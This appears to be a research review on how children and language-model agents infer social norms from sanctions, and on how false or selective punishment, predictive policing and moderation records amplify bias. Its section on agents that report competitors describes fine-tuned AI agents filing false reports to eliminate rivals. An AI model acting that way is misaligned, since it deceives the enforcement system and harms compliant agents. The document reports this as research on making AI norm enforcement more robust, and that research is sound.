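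The children in that study had learned a game with rules, but Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) found that three-year-olds could infer a norm after seeing an adult do something once, even when the adult gave no sign that there was a rule. The children then protested when someone else acted differently. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) cites the 2016 study as evidence that children as young as three can both learn and generalise social rules.

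In both studies, the children formed their expectations without seeing any punishments. They did the sanctioning themselves, and in the second study they enforced a norm that nobody else held. The inference may often serve children well, because much of what adults show them is the accepted way to do something. But a child who applied it to every adult habit would infer many norms that don't exist.

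According to Partington and colleagues, a 2012 study by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello suggests that children apply moral norms to everyone but conventional norms only to a particular group. The bias towards inclusive rules on the island might therefore have been stronger if the rule had been about hurting someone rather than wearing a ribbon.

### A specialised faculty or general learning

Nativists think that children learn norms so early because humans have inherited mental mechanisms specifically for learning them. Heyes takes the model by Sripada and Stich as representative. In that model, one mechanism detects signs of a norm, infers its content and passes it to a second, which stores the norm and motivates people to obey it and to punish those who don't. Nativists cite the presence of norms in every known culture, the protests of three-year-olds, and people's willingness to follow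 norms when they gain nothing by it, such as tipping in a restaurant they will never visit again.

Heyes agrees that norms are important but doubts that genes supply special machinery for them. She divides normative behaviour into compliance, enforcement and commentary (talk about what is appropriate). In her account, much of this behaviour depends on general learning processes that humans share with many other animals. The explicit part, which she calls a "cognitive gadget", is reasoning about what people ought to do. It is specific to norms, but it has evolved culturally, and children build it through social interaction. She also objects that defining norms as rules in the head presupposes how the mind represents them. She offers her account as a framework for testing and does not claim to have shown that it is right.

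The experiments on the scope of rules give general learning some support, since the same size principle applies to dice and to the meanings of words. Endress and Ahmed (2022), in *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, similarly compare working out what another group finds acceptable, even though its members' behaviour varies, to learning the English past-tense rule despite exceptions such as "went". However, the size principle applies only to candidate rules that the learner already has in mind. It does not explain where those candidates or their priors come from, and a nativist could say that they are innate. The children's age does not show that they are innate, because a three-year-old has already had three years of correction from adults.

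Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023), two of whom worked on the studies of children's protests, accept many of Heyes's criticisms of nativism but think her alternative is too lean. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* rejects a single norm system and proposes that the mechanisms supporting norms vary between norms and between individuals.

Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, argue that Heyes faces a dilemma. If compliance and enforcement are enough for normativity, many cognitively simple species may qualify. Even female fruit flies copy one another's choice of mates, and these preferences spread as local traditions without needing enforcement. If commentary is also necessary, Heyes's definition excludes animals without language.

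Monsó and Moore also ask where normative language came from. Someone who says "I do not like your behaviour" reports their own reaction, while someone who says "Your behaviour is inappropriate" appeals to a standard that others are supposed to share. A nativist can attribute the second kind of remark to an evolved norm psychology. Monsó and Moore think Heyes still needs to explain how people came to make such remarks without already having the concept of a norm.

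## How well language model agents learn norms from sanctions

Language models read about many human norms during training, so a model that behaves well in a familiar setting may not have learned anything there. To test whether a model can learn norms from sanctions, researchers need norms it could not have read about. Two studies from autumn 2026 used silly rules to test normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction which norms a group enforces and to act on them.

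### A newcomer in a simulated café

In *NormGym*, designed by Li, Zhang and colleagues, a language model controls a newcomer in a café drawn as a grid. The newcomer shares the café with five to nine other agents, and every agent has a task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a particular door. A hidden norm applies to everyone. When an agent breaks it, a red cross appears on that agent for one step and the agent loses 20 points, twice what it earns for reaching a goal. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer has violations to observe. The crosses are always correct, so the newcomer does not have to allow for false reports. It also never has to punish anyone, so the test does not cover metanorms.

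The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step the model receives a picture of the café and a list of everyone's positions, chooses whether to move or wait, and writes down its best guess at the norm. Li and colleagues then freeze the final guess and test the newcomer in new episodes, half of them in the café and half in another place, such as a library or a bank. They arrange the starting points and goals so that the shortest route breaks the norm. A newcomer could comply by standing still, so the main measure, joint success, requires it to reach both goals without breaking the norm.

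The 50 norms belong to four families. The table shows joint success (%) in the café for the three strongest models, for one of them when it knew the norm from the start, and for people.

| Family | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the norm | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12 norms) | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
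| Procedure (11) | Nobody may move on two turns in a row | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| Coordination (16) | The queue must bend one step to the left | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| Allocation (11) | Each social group has its own exit | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 | 67.0 |
| All | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 | 88.0 |

The models had little trouble with the tasks themselves. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7 per cent of its goals. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success doubled when it knew the norm, so most of its failures came from not finding the norm rather than not being able to follow it. The norms the models did learn carried over fairly well to other places, where Claude Opus 5 scored 51.3 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.7 per cent. Four smaller models scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent in the café.

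The human figure of 88 per cent reflects the best attempt at each norm rather than an average. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. If every attempt simply succeeded or failed, and all the norms were equally hard, people who succeeded 41 per cent of the time would produce the same figure. An average person might therefore do no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Li and colleagues included people to check that the norms were learnable, and the result shows that they were.

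Li and colleagues also trained ordinary reinforcement learners for a million steps, with a separate learner for each norm. The better of two designs reached 12.7 per cent joint success. The penalties seem mainly to have made these learners keep still: they waited on about 55 per cent of steps, and did nothing but wait in about a fifth of the café tests. Without penalties, they reached nearly all their goals but usually broke the norm.

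### Learning from one's own sanctions and from other people's

Because the models wrote down their guesses about the norm, Li and colleagues could see what changed those guesses. They used a language model to score how well each guess matched the real norm. Human raters checked a sample of the scores and agreed with about 70 per cent of them. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over roughly the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the newcomers kept breaking the norm and being penalised for it.

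The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after it saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but it kept the inferred rule until it received a penalty itself at step 96.

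Those 173 moves were overwhelming evidence against the rule. In this café every violation leads to a penalty, so one unpunished move would have been enough to reject it. Even if the community had punished only 3 per cent of violations, the chance that all 173 would go unpunished would have been 0.97¹⁷³, or about 0.5 per cent. An observer applying Bayes's theorem would have dropped the belief long before step 96.

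Part of the difference may come from how the test presents the evidence. When the newcomer breaks the norm, the prompt describes the violation in words, and the model's memory keeps up to five such violations after they have dropped out of its record of the last ten steps. Sanctions on other agents appear only as crosses in the picture. The memory lists where the others were but not which of them received a cross, so the model soon loses any sanction it doesn't mention in its own notes. This cannot fully explain the mistake about the 173 moves, since the others made about three of them per step and the last ten steps would have contained around 30. But the experiment changes two things at once: how well the evidence is recorded, and whether it comes from the newcomer's own experience or other agents'. Human participants, who used the same interface, said they relied mainly on watching others,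 or equally on that and their own experience.

In group chats, where all the evidence is text, the strongest models seem to learn more from others. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) placed models in simulated chats whose members followed a hidden norm and reacted when the model broke it. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, backed down or changed its tone in 84.3 per cent of the chats in which members sanctioned it, while the weakest of six models did so in 57.6 per cent. Direct criticism worked better than mockery, which the models may not always have recognised as a sanction. These responses show that the models noticed disapproval, but a model could apologise without knowing what it had done wrong.

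Jacniacki and Bilski also looked at chats in which the model broke the norm at least once. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to break the norm in a smaller share of their later actions when other members had demonstrated it more often before the first breach (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). For the four other models, the correlations were close to zero. An easy norm could produce a similar correlation, because a model would break it later and less often, but one might then expect the same pattern in the weaker models too.

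### Practising on other norms

Li and colleagues tried to teach the missing skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The most successful training combined choosing a permitted action with judging whether another agent's move would break the norm. Joint success rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent, or seven of 51 test episodes.

The model improved far more at the exercises than at the full test. In exercises on norms it had not practised, its accuracy in judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4 to 83.6 per cent, and its accuracy in choosing actions rose from 26.0 to 56.9 per cent. In the full test, its guesses about the norm still hardly changed after it watched other agents. One possible reason is that the exercises supplied a history of earlier moves and sanctions, whereas in the full test the model had to detect sanctions as they happened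 and keep track of what they implied.

### A debate with a hidden condition of entry

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) uses exclusion as the sanction. Two members of a community, both run by GPT-5 nano, discuss difficult exam questions, and a newcomer run by a weaker model, Gemma 3 4B, tries to join them. If the newcomer's latest message follows the community's norm, the members share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer correctly. Otherwise, they reply only "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and gradually takes part more over 50 questions.

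The 48 norms concern the form of a message. Some require a symbol, such as a check mark, or a particular number of words or paragraphs. Others involve invented words. For example, one requires members to write "drendal" instead of "and".

In the simplest version, the newcomer has only a memory of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the norm, even when Wynn and colleagues ran it on a version of Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent. They conclude that a newcomer needs a component dedicated to norms as well as a memory.

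That conclusion may be too strong, because the prompt for this version only tells the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others will not engage, and never mentions that the community might have a norm. Such a hint greatly helped some models in *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026), which used 38 group chats in which members followed an unstated norm and nobody sanctioned anyone. Claude Fable 5 wrote a suitable next message in 47.4 per cent of the chats, and in 81.6 per cent when the prompt mentioned that there might be a local pattern or norm. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved even more, to 84.2 per cent. The hint made little difference to GPT-5.5, and Mistral Medium 3.1 did worse with it. So some models can learn a norm purely from watching people comply, but may not try unless prompted to look for one.

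Wynn and colleagues then added what they call normative modules. Each module edits the newcomer's message before the members see it, and can run on a different model from the newcomer's. They compared four designs.

- **Direct Edit** reads past conversations and makes the message consistent with the communication patterns in them. It never states a rule.
- **Infer + Edit** first summarises the community's criteria in a sentence or two, then edits the message to meet them.
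- **Contrastive** compares conversations between members with conversations in which members refused to engage with the newcomer. It looks for the simplest rule that explains the difference, and revises the rule as new conversations come in.
- **Theory of Mind** records what the newcomer believes the norm is, what each member seems to believe, and how strongly each member appears to be teaching or enforcing it. It combines these records into a rule.

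All four methods did better than memory alone. Direct Edit did best, with messages following the norm 61 per cent of the time on average. Infer + Edit reached 63 per cent on Gemma 4 31B but only 6 per cent on the smaller Qwen3 8B, perhaps because a wrong summary spoils every later edit. Extra reasoning about other minds did not help much. In a trial on six norms, agents with the Theory of Mind module followed the norm 20.0 per cent of the time, and 21.1 per cent when they also considered what the members thought of the newcomer.

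Compliance also depended on the type of norm. Messages followed norms that required only a small insertion, such as a symbol, 61 per cent of the time, but they followed norms that required a word an exact number of times only 17 per cent of the time. A model may infer a counting rule and still miscount, so a low score does not always mean that it failed to infer the norm. Other differences are harder to explain as errors in carrying out a known rule. With Direct Edit on Qwen3 8B, messages began with the invented word "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when the norm required it, but they began with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time when the norm required that word. The two rules have the same form, so a learner that understood one should have been able to follow the other.

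### Copying habits along with the norm

Members of a community also do things that nobody enforces. In a second experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits, such as adding a star or an invented word, that had no effect on whether members engaged with anyone. They counted how often the newcomer copied any of these habits, a behavior psychologists call over-imitation.

The combinations of module and model that followed the norm most often also copied the most habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take sanctions into account, copied somewhat less. Habits also appeared in the rules that the modules wrote down, so the copying was not just careless editing. In one community, where the norm was to include a lightning bolt, the Theory of Mind module's rule was that every response must contain a lightning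 bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another, where the norm was to include a star, the Contrastive module's rule left out the star and listed only "velmish".

Young children over-imitate too, but preschool children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside. Wynn and colleagues tested whether models would do the same. They limited messages to 200 words, which the newcomer and the modules knew, and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that copied selectively would have dropped these habits and still followed the norm.

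Instead, both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply in nearly every combination. For Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the modules, both fell by more than half with all four designs. Wynn and colleagues infer that the models kept copying and ran out of space. The largest drops came where copying had been most common, which supports this. Long habits could also have hurt by making a small symbol harder to spot among the sonnets.

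Language model agents also often copy others in settings without norms. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), players searched for the most rewarding location and could see one another's choices. Language model agents copied in 77 per cent of rounds, compared with 54 per cent for people. How much an agent copied was only weakly related to how well it did.

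Copying can help an individual agent but leave the group worse informed. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown payoffs. With one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the option an agent copied was better than any it had found itself 93 per cent of the time. But the agents soon settled on a few options and stopped trying the rest, and they earned about half as much per unit of computation as agents that worked alone. A simple algorithm with the same access to its peers did benefit from watching them. A newcomer that copies every habit has a similar problem, because it never learns what happens when it leaves one out.

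### Why the two tests seem to disagree

*NormGym* includes a test of unenforced behaviour with a much better result. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents an extra habit, either using the same exit or pausing after every move. The model never named the habit as the norm, and it kept full joint success on six of the eight. It did worse on the other two, which each forbade a particular door. In one of these, it inferred rules about queueing and giving way from the others' pauses and missed the ban on the door.

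The two studies count copying differently. Joint success requires only that the newcomer reach its goals without a violation, so a newcomer that copied the others' pauses could still get a full score. Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit, even when the newcomer also followed the norm. The café test was easier to pass because it used a stronger model and only norms that this model had already mastered. A stronger model might not be enough in the debate, where better norm-following went along with more copying.

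The newcomers also had different evidence. In the café, a sanction immediately follows a single move, so a newcomer that walks without pausing and receives no cross learns that pausing is not compulsory. In the debate, a refusal applies to a whole message. If a newcomer leaves out both the lightning bolt and the star and the members refuse to engage, the refusal supports a rule about either symbol equally, as with eating and littering in the park. If it then includes both and gains entry, it cannot tell which one mattered. It could find out by leaving out only the star, or by noticing that members without the star habit still take part. But the Theory of Mind module receives the members' messages without labels showing who wrote them, which makes individual habits harder to recognise.

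The instructions also explain some of the copying. Under the Direct Edit prompt, the model's task is to write a message that matches the patterns in earlier conversations, so a model that copies a star is following instructions. Under the other three prompts, the task is to identify the norm, and two of them include an explanation that members exclude or ignore those who break it. Over-imitation by those modules is therefore better evidence of a failure to identify the norm. In the first experiment, copying a star may also have been a sensible precaution, because an unnecessary star does almost no harm and a missing one might lead to exclusion. It is much harder to justify a sonnet in a 200-word message as a precaution.

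The strongest models also infer rules that nobody enforces, even without deliberate distractions. Li and colleagues had a language model divide the final guesses in the café into separate rules and classify them. It classified 43 per cent of Claude Opus 5's rules as spurious and another 29 per cent as restatements of the instructions, such as avoiding collisions. In one case, Claude Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. An imaginary rule lowers joint success only if it stops the newcomer from reaching its goals or leads it to break the real norm. Claude Opus 5 could therefore have the highest score and still infer many rules that the community doesn't have, much like Cranefield and colleagues' cautious newcomer, so high scores in the café are compatible with over-imitation in the debate.

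### Newer models

Newer models than those in either study are now in use, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Argon 4. Recent results on these models are only indirect evidence about norms, because they concern learning from others without sanctions. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a model worked separately on the same mathematical problems and had a message board that nobody told them to use. Three of 13 models gained clearly from it. Argon 4 improved the most, from 0.629 to 0.943 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gained about 0.1. Claude Opus 5.5 posted nothing. Using data that a colleague has written out is also much easier than inferring a rule from a colleague's punishment.

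*OpenSocialJax* (2026) is a test that depends more on observation. Its agents share an environment with hidden rules about how it works. Claude Opus 5.5 was the strongest model in both of the test's environments. It watched which tools the other agents were using and chose one that complemented them, which suggests that it can use other agents' behaviour as evidence. However, agents that discovered a hidden rule did not always use it.

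## False and selective punishment, and how it amplifies bias

In *NormGym*'s café, every violation led to a penalty, and nothing else did. Neither is guaranteed in real groups. Some punishments are false, meaning that the person punished broke no rule, and these can lead an observer to infer norms that don't exist. Enforcement can also be selective, with some people more likely than others to be punished for the same violation. This can make a real norm look stricter for those people, or make them look worse behaved than everyone else.

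### Punishing people who cooperate

The Bayesian learners described earlier assumed that people punish about 1 per cent of harmless acts. In some groups the figure may be much higher. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities play the same game in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common project. Each contributed token gave each of the four players 0.4 tokens, so the group gained but the contributor lost. After seeing what the others had contributed, a player could spend one token to deduct three from another player. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, and nobody learned who had punished them.

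Herrmann and colleagues call a punishment antisocial if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. Players in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham did little of this, and players in Muscat and Athens did the most. In some cities, players punished high contributors as harshly as low ones.

An observer in such a group learns little from a punishment. In the park example, each punishment multiplied the odds of a rule by 30. If people there punished 10 per cent of harmless acts instead of 1 per cent, the factor would be only 3, and at 30 per cent, the same rate as for violations, a punishment would be no evidence. If an observer wrongly assumed the rate was 1 per cent, two stray punishments would raise its belief in a candidate rule from a prior of 1 per cent to 90 per cent, unless it also counted the times when the same act went unpunished.

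Revenge is one likely motive for antisocial punishment. In most cities, players who lost tokens to punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next, and the effect was highly significant in seven cities. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some players may resent people who make them look bad, or may want to punish anyone who behaves differently from the others. If conformity is the motive, an observer who inferred a norm against standing out would be right.

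Antisocial punishment is not quite the same as false punishment, because its definition compares the target's contribution with the punisher's rather than with a norm. If a player who contributes two tokens punishes someone who contributed four, the punishment counts as antisocial, even though both players may have broken a norm of contributing generously.

Contributions averaged 18 tokens in Boston and 5.7 in Athens, and across the 16 cities they fell steeply as antisocial punishment rose (a correlation of −0.90). Some of this difference existed before anyone had been punished, since people in cities with more antisocial punishment also contributed less in the first round. Where antisocial punishment was common, low contributors also raised their contributions by less after being punished. They may have seen no point in contributing more if they would be punished anyway, or they may not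 have taken the punishment as a criticism of their low contribution.

### Agents that report their competitors

Language model agents can also punish for advantage. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) built three competitive environments. In one, marketing agents write posts to win votes from simulated users. In another, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and users choose between the answers. In the third, agents catch fish from a shared lake whose fish stock can collapse if they take too many. Agents can report one another for breaking the norms, and in the simplest version any report permanently removes the reported agent.

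Half of the agents were generally compliant. The other half ran on copies of the same model that Ye and Steinhardt had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code. This training didn't involve reporting, but in the marketing and chatbot environments the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports against competitors, so compliant agents disappeared nearly as fast as violators. In the fishing environment, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate, and violators disappeared faster. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that an agent benefits from removing any rival in the first two environments, but benefits most from removing those who overfish in the fishing environment.

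They then tried several ways of handling reports. The table gives a score for how well each method removed violators while sparing compliant agents. Removing agents at random would score 1.

| What happens after a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is out | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| A small language model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| As above, and reporters are out if the check fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
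| Reports count according to the reporter's reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| As above, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing reporters whose reports fail the check was worse than random among the chatbots, because honest agents sometimes make mistakes too. The reliability methods instead give each agent a score,

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f),

where *v* is the number of its reports that the check upheld and *f* the number it rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a total for the target, and the check takes place only when the total reaches 2/3. A new agent can trigger a check alone, but an agent with a poor record needs others to report the same target.

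An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true and false reports. With 20 reports upheld and 10 rejected, its score is still 22/33, or 2/3. The version with growing penalties replaces *f* with 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*), which lowers the same agent's score to 0.12. This version ranked first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of environment and type of violator. Ye and Steinhardt report that, when both methods removed violators at the same rate, their best method removed compliant agents half as often as the simplest one.

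Growing penalties could eventually silence honest reporters as well. An agent whose reports are wrong 5 per cent of the time would have a score of 0.68 after 100 reports, but only 0.20 after 1,000. The experiments lasted 15 rounds, which may be too few for this to matter.

All the agents read the norms in their instructions, so the experiments do not directly show what a newcomer would learn from false reports. A newcomer to the marketing or chatbot environment would probably learn very little, because agents saw only a list of who had been removed, without reasons, and the list contained compliant agents and violators in similar proportions. If false reports fell mainly on the most successful agents, a newcomer might even infer a norm against whatever made them successful. A newcomer also could not score reporters in the same way, because checking a report requires already knowing the norms.

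### Equal conduct, unequal punishment

An observer can be misled even when every punishment is deserved. Suppose two groups each perform 1,000 acts and break a rule in 10 per cent of them. Enforcers watch a random 60 per cent of the first group's acts and a random 20 per cent of the second's, and punish every violation they see.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Violations | 100 | 100 |
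| Acts watched | 600 | 200 |
| Punishments | 60 | 20 |
| Punishments per watched act | 10% | 10% |

A learner that sees only the punishments may conclude that the rule is stricter for group A, or that group A's members have worse characters. It will also be confident that the groups differ in some way. If a punishment were equally likely to fall on either group, a split as uneven as 60 to 20 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. More data of the same kind would only increase the learner's confidence. Dividing each group's punishments by the number of its acts that were watched removes the error, because the rate is 10 per cent for both groups.

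That correction works only if the bias is in who gets watched. Suppose instead that enforcers watch 600 acts by each group but leave two thirds of group B's violations unpunished. The punishments are again 60 and 20, but dividing by watched acts gives 10 per cent for group A and 3.3 per cent for group B. To find the true rates, the learner would need a record of the 40 violations that enforcers saw and did not punish.

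Even from that record, the learner can't tell whether the group accepts the leniency as an exemption or enforcers are playing favourites, because the counts are the same in both cases. The manager's unpunished phone call raised the same question. What people say about the enforcers may help, as may the learner's own beliefs about how biased they are.

### When past punishments decide whom to watch

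Suppose that enforcers can watch 800 acts in each round and divide their attention based on the last round's punishments. If they watch each group in proportion to its punishments, they watch 600 and 200 acts again, so the initial bias stays at 3 to 1. If they watch in proportion to the square of the punishments, the ratio becomes 9 to 1 and then 81 to 1.

| Round | Acts watched, in proportion to punishments (A / B) | Acts watched, in proportion to their square (A / B) |
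|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 / 200 | 600 / 200 |
| 2 | 600 / 200 | 720 / 80 |
| 3 | 600 / 200 | 790 / 10 |

This growth is called bias amplification. An initial disparity in enforcement grows because later enforcement is learned from earlier enforcement. It can happen without anyone squaring the numbers, because enforcers who concentrate on the few places with the most recorded violations are also responding more than proportionally. If the enforcers first divided punishments by the number of acts watched, they would find a punishment rate of 10 per cent for both groups and watch 400 acts of each from the second round on.

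The analysis comes from research on predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to suggest where police should patrol. Laws are written down, unlike most norms in this report, but the statistical problem is the same. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly across the city, but arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the rest.

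Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold such software, on the Oakland police records. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The gap between the algorithm's predictions for targeted places and for other places then kept growing.

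Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the effect mathematically. In their model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

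When both areas have the same crime rate, the proportion of colours settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and on chance in the early draws. If the urn starts with 60 balls of one colour and 20 of the other, the first area ends up with 75 per cent of the visits on average, and the process does not move that share towards the correct 50 per cent. Proportional watching kept the same 3 to 1 ratio in the two-group example.

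If the rates differ even slightly, the outcome is more extreme. With crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the officer eventually visits only the second area, because each of its balls produces new balls a little faster and the advantage compounds. This can take a very long time. If the 10 per cent area starts with 60 balls and the 11 per cent area with 20, it would typically take tens of millions of visits just for the two to draw level. The process is faster when the rates differ more. In Ensign and colleagues' simulation of the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime, the officer ended up visiting only one of them, although its fair share would have been 57 per cent of visits.

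Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because those records arrive no matter where the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60 per cent of the visits, which is close to the correct 57. But this result assumes that residents of both areas report crime at the same rate.

### Does the loop occur in practice?

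The main objection to this work is that police departments mostly use the software to forecast crimes such as burglary from victims' reports, not drug offences from arrests. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) make this point in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*. They analysed arrests from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, either the algorithm or a police analyst drew up a map of 20 areas for officers to patrol.

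The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts', but the algorithm's areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher there.

This is evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than they already were, but it is weaker evidence against a feedback loop. The analysts' maps may have had the same bias, and Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether arrests were biased under both the maps and the algorithm. They also had no data on stops and searches. The trial compared individual days, so it could not detect a disparity that builds up over months. Mohler, a co-author, had developed the algorithm.

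Another objection to the Oakland study is that Lum and Isaac did not have predictions that police had actually used (The Markup, 2021). PredPol replied to critics that its algorithm contains no data on race, but in a segregated city location can reveal much the same information.

Simulations suggest that ordinary policing has the same problem. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight combinations of settings. They compared PredPol's method with hot spots policing, a simpler practice that sends officers to areas with a lot of recorded crime. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol's method had the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and white neighbourhoods in five of the eight combinations, and detected the most crime in seven.

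Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol's method nevertheless amplified bias faster and might do worse over a longer period. But in five settings, the gap in police presence changed fastest under a version of hot spots policing that used only the last month's crimes. In some cases, the feedback loop also sent too many police to white neighbourhoods. Feedback amplifies whatever disparity is in the records, so it does not necessarily harm the group that people expect.

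Semsar and colleagues also review two studies that disagree about where the bias comes from. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá and found that even predictions based on victims' reports included too few hot spots in districts where victims rarely report crime. Chapman and colleagues gave PredPol's method crimes scattered at random, and hot spots still appeared within 48 days. Chapman and colleagues blamed the model, but no hot spots appeared when they removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues suggest that limited resources may be the cause, since the simulation sent police only to the ten highest-ranked areas. Sending police only to those areas is an extreme case of responding more than proportionally to past records.

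### Gaps in moderation records

Social media platforms keep large records of the posts they have removed or labelled, which developers can use to train models. These records contain both false and selective punishment. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, judged 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand. In a random sample, 2.7 per cent broke the rules, but Bluesky had labelled only 0.6 per cent, so at least three quarters of the violations had no label. Among unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, 34.6 per cent broke the rules.

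The researchers also found no violation in 16.3 per cent of a sample of labelled posts. Bluesky's overall rate may differ, because the sample contained equal numbers of each type of label. A model that treated every unlabelled post as acceptable would learn from many pairs of posts with no real difference between them, only one of which was labelled.

Majumdar and colleagues also compared models that received Bluesky's written policy with models that received examples of past decisions. On random posts, the best score on a combined measure of precision and recall was 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with examples, so a model can learn a good deal from past decisions. In this comparison, they did not examine whether the models' mistakes fell more heavily on particular groups of users.

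Enforcement also varies with the type of offence. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, estimated that moderators of the 97 most popular communities on Reddit removed about 5 per cent of violating comments in 2016 and 11 per cent in 2020. They were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove misogyny and inflammatory political claims. Someone who learned Reddit's norms from removals alone might think misogyny was acceptable.

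Who moderates also affects which users benefit from removals. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, simulated teams of moderators using ratings that 16,221 people in the United States gave to 102,463 comments. They measured how much removals would reduce the toxicity each group perceived. As the share of men on a team rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the reduction for women fell from 22.5 to 12 per cent. In four simulations based on real populations, including one that matched the US population, Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6 and 13.5 per cent. A model trained on such decisions could learn that comments mainly offensive to Black people break no norm.

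Automated systems can make the opposite mistake and flag harmless speech. Chen and Lee cite research in which both algorithms and users disproportionately flagged people's accounts of experiencing racial discrimination as toxic. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared human judgements of 500 sentences with the results of four training-data filters and three safety filters. The annotators would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the training-data filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of what the safety filters flagged. If developers train new models on text that passes such filters, the mistakes will affect those models too.

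There is less evidence that training on moderation records amplifies bias. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025) trained classifiers to detect moderated posts and warns that they may develop biases about certain cultures or minorities. A direct test would have to follow a model through many rounds of moderating posts and retraining on its own decisions. Majumdar, Park, Chen and their co-authors each studied a single stage of that process.

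### Correcting a biased record

The most basic correction is to record what enforcers watched and did not punish, which is easy at the time and much harder afterwards. Park and colleagues reconstructed the missing cases on Reddit by training classifiers to pick out comments that might break a norm, then asking people to judge a sample. Because they trained the classifiers on comments that moderators had removed, the method could miss types of violation that moderators never punish.

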